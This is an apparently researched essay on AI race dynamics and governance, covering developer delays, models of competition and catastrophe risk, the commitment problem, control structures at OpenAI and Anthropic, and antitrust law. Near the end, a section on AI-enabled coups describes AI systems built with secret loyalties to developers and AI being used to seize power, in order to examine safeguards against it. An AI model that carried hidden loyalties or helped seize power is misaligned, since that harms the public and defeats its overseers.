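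Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how each delay would affect a developer's chances. If three developers were level and one finished six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to 31%. A delay of two or three days would lower it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic gave up little of its competitive position, and its rivals have little reason to change speed.

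A recurring delay could have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasters' model and found that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's.

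In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days badly inadequate and compares the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. His criticism is fair if the danger requires a long stop, but a short trial can reveal practical problems before a stricter rule applies to everyone.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the November delay is a sacrifice. A commenter on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Moving more than 100 people is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, and it could slow capability research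 for longer than postponing the run does.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported, which is evidence that shareholders don't always oppose restraint. But rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Shareholders may also have welcomed better security, or judged that six weeks would cost the company almost nothing.

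Anthropic chose this delay nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause, so a company can hold back without having promised to. Holding back would be harder if a rival were about to overtake Anthropic in January while Anthropic's security was still inadequate. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, but in a close race with a careless rival, its policy would leave that decision to its leaders.

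## Whether fewer developers would race less

An AI company with fewer rivals has fewer careless ones to worry about, and it can trust an agreement more easily because fewer companies could break it. People who want to slow the race therefore sometimes favour a small number of developers, or a single merged project. Others argue that competition makes AI safer, because customers and staff can leave a careless company, and that it keeps any one company from dominating the rest. Economic models support both sides, partly because they cover different harms.

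### How splitting an industry favours speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

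A simpler race, with invented numbers, behaves the same way. If the winner's AGI is safe, the winner gets 300 and the losers get nothing. If it causes a catastrophe, every firm loses 200. The chance of a catastrophe equals the share of its resources that the winner spends on speed, so spending 30% on speed means a 30% chance. A firm's chance of building AGI first is its share of the industry's total speed. Firms discount the future at 5% a year, and AGI would take two years on average if they spent everything on speed. The table shows what happens when each firm does what is best for itself.

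| Firms sharing the same resources | Chance of catastrophe | Average years until AGI | What each firm expects when AGI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if all firms' resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 12.2 | 218 | 13.0% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 7.8 | 60 | 24.7% |
| 3 | 29.0% | 6.9 | 13 | 28.9% |
| 4 | 30.7% | 6.5 | −9 | 30.8% |
| 6 | 32.4% | 6.2 | −31 | 32.8% |

More firms make the race more dangerous because a firm's own safety work matters only if that firm arrives first, which is less likely when it has more rivals. Most of the added danger comes with the second firm. Mergers that reduced six firms to three would lower the chance of catastrophe by only about three percentage points.

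### Racing toward an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from AGI only below a critical market size, above which they expect to lose but race anyway. In the example, that size is between three and four firms. With six firms, each expects to lose 31 when AGI arrives, so all would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that dropped out while the others carried on would expect to lose 65, because it would face the same danger with no chance of the prize. Wioletta Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan found a similar trap for two states.

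A rule that binds every company reduces the pressure on each to sacrifice safety, so a company may support it out of self-interest. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could explain why AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development.

The critical size also matters for policies that limit computing power or other resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer below the critical size and more dangerous above it. The last column of the table shows the same reversal. When there are few firms, AGI is worth having and they lose out by waiting, which tempts them to skimp on safety. Firms with more resources will get there soon anyway, so they can be more careful. When there are many firms, each would rather put AGI off, so it goes a little slower. If all of them have plenty of resources, AGI will come soon whatever one firm does,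 so each has less reason to hold back.

In an industry with few firms, a limit on computing power could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. In the example, however, doubling resources matters much less than the number of firms, except when there is only one firm.

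The economists also see merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more cautious, and Switzerland is advancing a similar model. Suppose that a perfectly safe public project joins the six firms in the example, has the same resources as one of them, and spends 30% of those resources on speed. The private firms barely change what they do, so the total chance of catastrophe falls from 32% to 28% almost entirely because the public project might win.

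If the same kind of project joins an industry of two firms, the total chance falls from 26% to 17%. The private firms become slightly less careful, because they expect to gain from AGI and now have another competitor that could build it first. A public project can therefore help even if its rivals don't follow its example, provided that it is safer than they are and has a realistic chance of winning.

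### Why two rivals might be the worst number

Mattias Polborn reached a different conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The loosest restrictions any player chooses determine the risk of catastrophe. A single developer takes no risk because it has nobody to beat. Two rivals take the most risk, and developers become more careful as more join.

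The next table covers the case where the prize is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe, and the danger rises in proportion to the power of the boldest player's technology. It shows the most cautious stable outcome, meaning one where no player would gain by changing only its own choice. It is also always stable for every player to be as reckless as possible.

| Players | Chance of catastrophe if 10% more power raises the odds against a rival by a third | Chance if 10% more power makes the odds 17 to 1 |
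|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

Polborn's formula gives lower figures for large groups, such as 2.6% instead of 3.4% for ten players. But it only ensures that no player would gain by loosening its restrictions slightly. At 2.6%, one of the ten could still gain by doubling the power of its technology. Extra competitors reduce the danger less when such large changes are taken into account, but they still reduce it in these cases.

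The danger falls with more players because a player that becomes a little bolder is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, while its own loss in a catastrophe stays the same. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues differs mainly because a firm's caution matters less when there are many competitors. In their example with six firms, a firm's safety work is wasted if another firm wins. In Polborn's model, all the players end up with a working technology, and any player that becomes bolder than the rest adds to the danger. Polborn's model fits better if several companies release similar systems within months of each other, and the other model fits better if everything depends on the first AGI.

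Polborn also assumes that every player's technology becomes dangerous at the same point, so a newcomer doesn't bring a separate chance of error. If each company could make its own fatal mistake, more companies would mean more chances of one. That is closer to Gan's result, in which each new developer added its own danger. In Polborn's model, the player most eager to win determines how much risk everyone takes. If a third player joins two others and values the prize twice as much as they do, the chance of catastrophe in the first column rises from 6.7% to 11%. So more competition is safer in this model only if the new competitors are no more reckless than the old ones.

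### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Competition also affects when companies release systems they have already built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release a system now, or test it for one period and release it in the next. Tests may miss a flaw, but a release reveals whether the system is safe, and the company can then withdraw an unsafe one. A company that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows later.

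Suppose a company serving the whole market would earn $100 million per period from a safe system or lose $500 million on an unsafe one, and each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Releasing immediately would lose an average of $20 million in the first period. If tests are perfectly reliable, two companies deciding together would therefore test before releasing. But a company that releases first gains extra customers in the second period if both systems prove safe. The chance of that is 72%, and the value of releasing first depends on how many customers the company keeps.

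| Market share the first company keeps | Value of going first | What the two companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $7 million | Both test first |
| 70% | $14 million | Both test first or both release early |
| 80% | $22 million | Both release early |

At 70%, a company that expects its rival to test will test too. If it expects the rival to release early, it also releases early, because the two companies then share the market and each expects to lose only $10 million in the first period. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of rush to the fear of missing out. The companies are in a coordination game, so assurance that the rival will test could prevent the rush. At 80%, assurance isn't enough, because each company gains by releasing early whatever the other does.

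Companies can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the two systems share the same flaws, so that one company's release shows whether the other's system is safe. There is a 22% chance that both are unsafe, tests catch only 80% of unsafe systems, and the first company to release keeps 60% of the market. The table shows expected profits over both periods in millions of dollars, with the row company's profit first.

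| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 23, 23 | 15, 31 |
| **Test first** | 31, 15 | 19, 19 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma in which testing, the careful choice, counts as defecting. Each does better by testing, whatever the other does, because it can let its rival find out whether the technology is safe. So both test and earn $19 million each, although they would have earned $23 million each by releasing together.

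A large advantage for the first company encourages companies to rush. Similarity between their systems also encourages this when tests are reliable, because both systems are then more likely to be safe and to compete for the same customers. If tests are unreliable, similarity instead gives companies a reason to wait and learn from each other. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, companies rush at lower levels of risk and wait too long at higher ones. At still higher levels, waiting is also best for their joint profits.

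"Too long" here refers only to the companies' own profits. If an unsafe system would do great harm to other people, society may want both companies to test first even when they would earn more by releasing. Choi and colleagues recommend making companies liable for part of the harm. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, a company receives a third of the total benefit, so it should pay for a third of the total harm. Liability doesn't remove the advantage of going first, so regulators may still have to prevent early releases directly.

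The model also assumes that withdrawing an unsafe system ends the damage. If the first release caused an irreversible catastrophe, nobody could use what it revealed, and waiting for a rival to release first would not protect anyone.

### When customers and recruits reward safety

Competition can make companies spend more on safety if accidents lose them business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells several competing companies access to its AI. The companies could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Both the provider and the companies can pay for extra safety training.

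An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from the others. In Tsoy's formulas, if there are five agencies with moderately similar services, cutting one agency's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the whole industry, because much of its gain comes out of its rivals' profits. If doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents, the agencies give their models about 50% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profits.

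The provider has a weaker incentive because it recovers only part of the benefit of its safety training through its fees, so it may spend too little. The training helps every agency, so the provider spends more on it when it has more customers. Competition can also reduce total spending on safety by shrinking the profits that pay for it. Tsoy's main model has only one provider and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether competition between frontier developers makes a catastrophe less likely.

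Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" among frontier developers, in which rivals copy the safety practices that help a company recruit. He adds that customers and the media sometimes also reward good practices, and that other companies can adopt published safety techniques. This is an argument for having several developers, because a researcher who objects to the only developer's practices can't leave for a better one.

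But recruits and customers can only reward what they notice. Customers soon find out that a chatbot gives bad advice, while outsiders cannot easily see that a company has raised the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. Market pressure is therefore likely to work best against frequent, visible failures.

Amodei also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Even if that is true and rivals copied its practices, the extra safety would have to outweigh the speed that he admits a leading company adds to the field. His experience of recruiting is evidence that practices spread, but it can't show which effect is larger.

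### How concentrated the frontier is

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) names three leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and counts xAI as a possible fourth. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) are about six months behind.

Some legal scholars fear that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training a leading model is expensive, but answering each additional question costs little, and the developer of a popular model collects more data from users. Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with demand. They cite an estimate of about $1 billion for training GPT-5, compared with perhaps $5 billion a year for running OpenAI's models and more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. They also argue that user data matters less now that developers improve models by training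 them in virtual environments.

Developers that trail the leader can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million, though that figure excluded the cost of the research behind it. The price of using models has also fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, a more capable model released later in 2025.

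For customers satisfied with a model as good as the best one from six months ago, the market is much less concentrated than it looks from counting only the leaders. A race, however, depends on how many companies could finish first. Under Gan's assumption about head starts, a company six months behind three equal leaders would still be a serious competitor, with about an 18% chance of winning compared with 27% for each leader. The 18% figure is probably too high for a company that catches up mainly by copying, because it can't copy a discovery nobody has made yet.

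The low cost of following the leaders also makes it hard to keep the number of developers small. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later. If the leaders merged or agreed to slow down, new companies could take their place unless a rule also restrained the newcomers.

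Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now, even if the leading developers had some market power, because the hope of high profits encourages innovation. They count rapid progress as a benefit of competition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues essentially agree that competition speeds up progress, but they treat that speed as a source of danger.

### Which harms each side counts

Polborn and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both study catastrophe, but leave the prices customers pay out of their central trade-off. Choi and colleagues count both the harm to society and the benefits to consumers, but in their main model they assume that competition divides a fixed profit without lowering prices. Tsoy includes prices and ordinary accidents but not catastrophes. Goldstein and Salib consider prices, quality and innovation, but don't weigh the dangers of a race when they argue against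 regulating market power.

Choi and colleagues mention another risk of concentration. If banks, hospitals and security agencies all rely on a few models, one flaw could disrupt them all at once. More companies would help only if their models had different flaws, which is doubtful if the companies copy one another.

A merger that makes a catastrophe less likely can be worthwhile even if it raises prices. In the example based on fixed resources, going from three firms to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3.4 percentage points. If the merger cost customers $100 billion in higher prices, it would still be worthwhile if a catastrophe would do more than about $3 trillion of damage, and a global one could do far more. But if two rivals are more reckless than three, as in Polborn's model, the merger would raise the risk of catastrophe as well as prices.

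None of these models includes political influence. This is a serious gap in the case for fewer developers, because a merger could make an accident less likely and still leave the merged company's owners with enough power to threaten everyone else.

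## Fear of what the winner could do with its power

In most models of the race, a company that loses is merely poorer. Some developers fear a worse outcome, in which whoever builds the most capable AI first can impose its will on everybody else. The argument that this fear keeps them racing has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI may give whoever controls it lasting power over other people.
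2. Nobody can now bind a future winner to share that power.
3. Each developer therefore prefers winning to trusting a rival, even one with similar aims.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued for the first premise in a podcast interview with Rodriguez. He expects whoever first builds an economy of robots run by superintelligence to gain "unheard-of economic and military advantages". A note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, goes further. *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI speeds up its own development enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

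The same note lists a less dramatic possibility: progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments cope without much difficulty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have similar doubts about decisive leads. A company also has no army, and it needs electricity, factories and a state's permission to operate. Kokotajlo himself thinks the most likely result is that AI takes power from everyone, including its developer. But developers can act on their fear of what a winner would do without being sure that a lead would be decisive.

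### Why a promise to share may be worthless

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both could save lives and money by agreeing beforehand on the division that a war would produce. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would like can fail because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody will be able to stop it. A state may attack a rival that is growing stronger because the rival's promise not to exploit its future strength, even if sincere, won't bind it once it is strong.

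Suppose two equal developers, Alder and Birch, will divide influence worth 100 between them. If they race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50, minus 10 for the danger that racing creates, which leaves 40. They could avoid that danger by pooling their work in Alder's laboratory and agreeing to share the influence equally. But once Alder controls the finished AI, it would have a 95% chance of winning a dispute with Birch, and the dispute would reduce its expected gain by 5. Alder therefore expects 90 from a dispute and would give Birch at most 10 to avoid one. Birch foresees this and chooses to race, because it expects more from racing than Alder would later be willing to give it.

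Birch would accept the deal if it were more than 75% confident that Alder would keep its word. Alder could also compensate Birch in advance, but it would have to hand over more than 30 before winning anything.

Developers with similar aims may still race. If Birch values Alder's use of the influence half as much as its own, racing is worth 65 to Birch and letting Alder finish first is worth 55. Birch would stop racing only if it valued Alder's use of the influence more than three-quarters as much as its own. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong, because two developers with nearly identical aims could trust each other.

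A smaller lead would also save the deal. If controlling the AI gave Alder only a 60% chance of winning a dispute, Alder would offer up to 45 to avoid one, which is better for Birch than racing. But Birch has to decide before it knows how large the lead will be. Even if it expected the full 45 when the lead was small, it would refuse the deal if it thought the chance of the 95% lead was more than one in seven. A critic who argues only that a decisive lead is unlikely therefore hasn't given Birch enough reason to stop racing.

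### The splits that created new developers

Emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how much this fear contributed to the company's founding. In May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI anyway, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The following February, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because he thought it wanted one mind to rule the world.

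OpenAI began as a non-profit, so its founders were not obviously looking for money. They distrusted Google's control, but their remedy was to give control to another small group. In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, govern the new laboratory and decide how to use its technology for the good of the world when the best use wasn't obvious.

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that a non-profit couldn't raise enough money, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 20 September Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and his co-founder Greg Brockman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't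 want such control, but Sutskever thought the negotiation had shown otherwise. Sutskever wrote that they all feared Demis Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

That email describes the commitment problem almost exactly, because Sutskever objected to what the structure would allow and not only to what Musk said he intended. He was also uneasy about Altman and asked him why the CEO title mattered so much and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying, and he left the board in February 2018.

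Someone motivated only by distrust would be content with a structure that nobody could control, themselves included, while an ambitious person would want control. By that standard, Musk's demands look like ambition, although someone who trusted only himself to handle AGI safely would have made the same demands. Sutskever's letter fits distrust better. Brockman's motives were mixed. Private notes from the period, which also became evidence, show him asking what would take him to $1 billion.

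Musk, who had invested $38 million in OpenAI's first years, later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company, Ruwitch (2026) reported, and OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit foundation. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for two hours, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict, and Musk announced that he would appeal. The jury never considered whether his accusations were true, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

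The verdict therefore doesn't help decide who betrayed whom. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk sued to slow a competitor, since he had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Musk denied this.

According to InterCapital, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its direction on AI safety. Dario Amodei later said in an interview that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. This is consistent with distrust of OpenAI's leaders, but also with wanting to be in charge. The founders did limit their own power more than Musk had offered to. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders believed AI might soon become "immensely powerful", and described a trust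 that would eventually elect most of the board. But the founders could have tried to limit the power of an existing developer instead of starting a new one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with people who distrusted an existing developer. Each split gave its founders more control over one company, but it also added a competitor, which reduced their control over the race.

### Who controls the companies now

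| Company | Who chooses the directors | What limits the people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven, one of them only with a board committee's consent. Shareholders elect three, and the founders have 50.1% of their votes. | The trust can replace three directors without the committee's consent. |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation appoints all of them. | The foundation can dismiss directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. |
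| Meta | Shareholders elect them, and Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes. | No other shareholder can outvote him. |

Meta has the simplest structure. Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, but some of his shares carry extra votes. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, also gave Musk shares with extra votes before its listing in June 2026.

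Anthropic's October 2026 filing describes a more elaborate arrangement, in which a company owned by seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. The founders decide by majority how to cast it, so any four are enough (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say over this vote. The special share disappears if the number of founders in the company stays below three for 90 days.

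The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant in November. Trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their own successors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trust elects a majority of the board, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove one of those directors, the seventh, who may cast the deciding vote. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the founders are expected to control this committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is to sit on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

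If the founders wanted to use a powerful model in a way that the trustees opposed, the trustees could replace three directors and might still lose a vote by four to three. According to the filing, the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

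When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, and Microsoft owned about 27%. The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company, and its safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. Formally, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's trust, but almost all the foundation's directors initially sat on the company's board too, so they would have had to overrule their own decisions.

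Formal control of an AI company can give a board little real power, as OpenAI has already shown. Its non-profit board had the right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but the staff's threat to leave forced it to take him back, and the board members most concerned with safety lost their seats (Fortune, 2026). The staff, helped by Microsoft's willingness to hire them, had more influence over the outcome than the charter did.

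Both companies designed these structures largely to keep investors from overriding the mission, but a rival would worry more about who could stop the founders. If OpenAI were considering whether to stop and let Anthropic finish first, it would not be much reassured that Amazon can't outvote Anthropic's founders. To trust the structure, OpenAI would need to see a body that the founders can't replace and that can block particular uses of a model as well as change directors.

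The rules would also have to be public and hard to amend. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust was not public. Even if it were published, OpenAI would still depend on trustees it had no part in choosing. OpenAI would have more reason for confidence if any change to the rules needed the consent of an outside party, perhaps OpenAI itself, and if inspectors could confirm that Anthropic had no secret models. The body would also need practical control over the computers, because otherwise the people running a model could ignore a vote to stop it.

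### Whether governments or contracts could bind the winner

Many people doubt that a government would let a company become powerful enough to threaten it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. A government that could still enforce the law after AGI arrived would solve much of the commitment problem between American companies. In the example, Birch could accept Alder's promise if it were more than 75% confident that a court would enforce the promise.

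This objection is strongest if officials understand what a developer has built before it becomes too powerful to regulate. They may not understand in time, because a company can use its most capable systems internally for months before the public sees them. Intervention can also shift a developer's fear from a rival to the government. A developer that trusts the courts but not the president may see little difference between a rival company winning and the president controlling the winner.

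A contract might be enough to ease this fear if developers mainly want money. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they reached an extraordinary level, measured as a share of the world's total output. The promise costs little now because such profits are unlikely, and a company that signs early can't know whether it will be the one that pays.

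If all the leading companies signed, the clause would also reduce the reward for winning. In RAND's model with a shared cost of 10, giving the public more than 30 of the winner's 100 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, even if the loser received nothing extra.

The clause depends on courts, so it fails in the case developers fear most, where the winner no longer has to obey courts. A company could also revise its promise long before then. In 2019 OpenAI capped the returns of its first outside investors at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, before it had made the enormous profits the cap was designed for. The non-profit received shares instead, which may prove valuable.

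Sharing profits also doesn't change who has control. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of its stock, into a public benefit fund. Neither step reduces the founders' 50.1%. Zinner reports that Google still owned 13.4% of the company after the listing, so it would share in the profits if Anthropic won, but its shares carry no vote on general matters. Google continues to race, perhaps because 13.4% is too little to make up for losing, or because it would lose more than money.

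### One project and the danger of a coup

If developers race because they fear one another, merging into a single project would remove that reason, but whoever controlled the project would have more power than any developer has now. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to merging in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which had just dismissed Altman, approached Dario Amodei about leading a combined company. Reuters reported that he declined.

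Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines whether the West should centralise AGI development in a single project. They find it very unclear whether this would be good or bad overall. Their tentative guess, given in Forethought's summary, is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Several projects can check one another because customers can compare them, employees can move between them, and a government that distrusts one can buy from another. A single project could keep its best models for itself without losing business to a rival.

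*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, describes how a small group might use such an advantage to seize power. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people's help, and soldiers or officials can refuse. AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work. The paper identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that later spread through the government and the armed forces. And a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

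In 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, then reinstated him after 700 employees threatened to resign. The threat worked because the company was worth little without them. If AI did nearly all the research, employees would lose most of this leverage, whether they wanted to defend a chief executive or stop one.

The worse a coup would be, the less extra risk of one a merger could justify. In the earlier example with fixed resources, merging the last two firms lowers the chance of catastrophe by about nine percentage points. If a permanent seizure of power were half as bad as a catastrophe, the merger would be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of such a seizure by more than about 18 points. Nobody can estimate that increase well, and it would depend heavily on how the project was run. Hadshar and Davidson therefore recommend working to improve whichever arrangement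 emerges, instead of pushing for one project or several.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest safeguards that would matter most in a single project. The project could publish rules for what its AI may do and train the AI to refuse to help with a coup, even if the project's head orders it. Independent auditors could search for secret loyalties. Separate bodies, such as different branches of government, could have access to the strongest models so that none had an overwhelming advantage. These measures reduce the danger only if the project's leaders can't switch them off.

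Shared ownership is a more ambitious answer. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores joint development by several governments, and its *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. One model is Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. In a podcast about the series, Forethought describes this approach as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project, and discusses voting rules that could make an American-led coalition workable.

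Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964. The United States, through the company Comsat, had about 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed the largest member's share plus at least 12.5 percentage points. The Americans could therefore block any decision but couldn't make important ones alone. A later agreement limited any member to 40% of the votes. An AGI project with similar rules might attract the leading country because that country would keep most of its influence, while its partners would have a veto if enough of them voted together.

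But the Americans still needed their partners after Intelsat's satellites were in orbit, because an international call needs a ground station at each end. That gave them a reason to respect Intelsat's rules. A country that hosted a finished AGI might not need its partners at all, and would then be in Alder's position. The partners would be safer if the project spread its data centres across several countries and no single member could run the model without the others' cryptographic keys. The host could still try to seize the equipment or copy the model, so the partners would have to put these protections in place before the model was powerful enough to be worth the attempt.

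## Competition law and agreements to slow down

Rival developers that agreed to slow down might be breaking the law. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, bans many agreements to compete less, and developers that agree to slow down are agreeing to compete less on the quality of their next models.

Suppose two AI companies each charge $20 a month, and competition would lead both to release a better model in January at the same price. The better model would be worth an extra $10 a month to each customer. If the companies agree to wait until July, each customer loses $60, as if the companies had agreed to raise the price by $10 a month for six months. With 50 million customers, the total loss is $3 billion.

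Unlike price fixing, the delay might prevent a disaster. If six months of safety work lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points, the expected benefit would exceed the customers' loss. But much of that benefit would go to people who aren't customers, and judges in antitrust cases mainly ask how an agreement affects competition.

### How courts judge agreements between rivals

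Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts apply it in two ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, so a court condemns them without asking whether they did any harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the damage. They sometimes apply the rule of reason even to a limit on output, if the product couldn't exist unless rivals cooperated. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game.

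A good motive may not make an agreement legal, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional code that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because it was based on the assumption that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they said competition made their models dangerous. They would have a better chance if they could show that cooperation benefited customers, for example by producing a more reliable safety test.

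Sharing safety findings carries the least legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and Felstead thinks such exchanges are unlikely to raise serious concerns. The risk grows if companies also reveal planned prices or release dates, because each can then relax its efforts without fear that a rival will surprise it. Some lawyers are suspicious even of defensive work. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies early access to its Mythos model to improve their security. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* quotes antitrust experts who thought this coalition might violate the Sherman Act.

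Common safety standards are riskier because they limit what each company may do with its own product. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and standards organisations that qualify, and those that notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But the law's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict what the members sell, so a venture that set its members' release dates would probably lose these protections.

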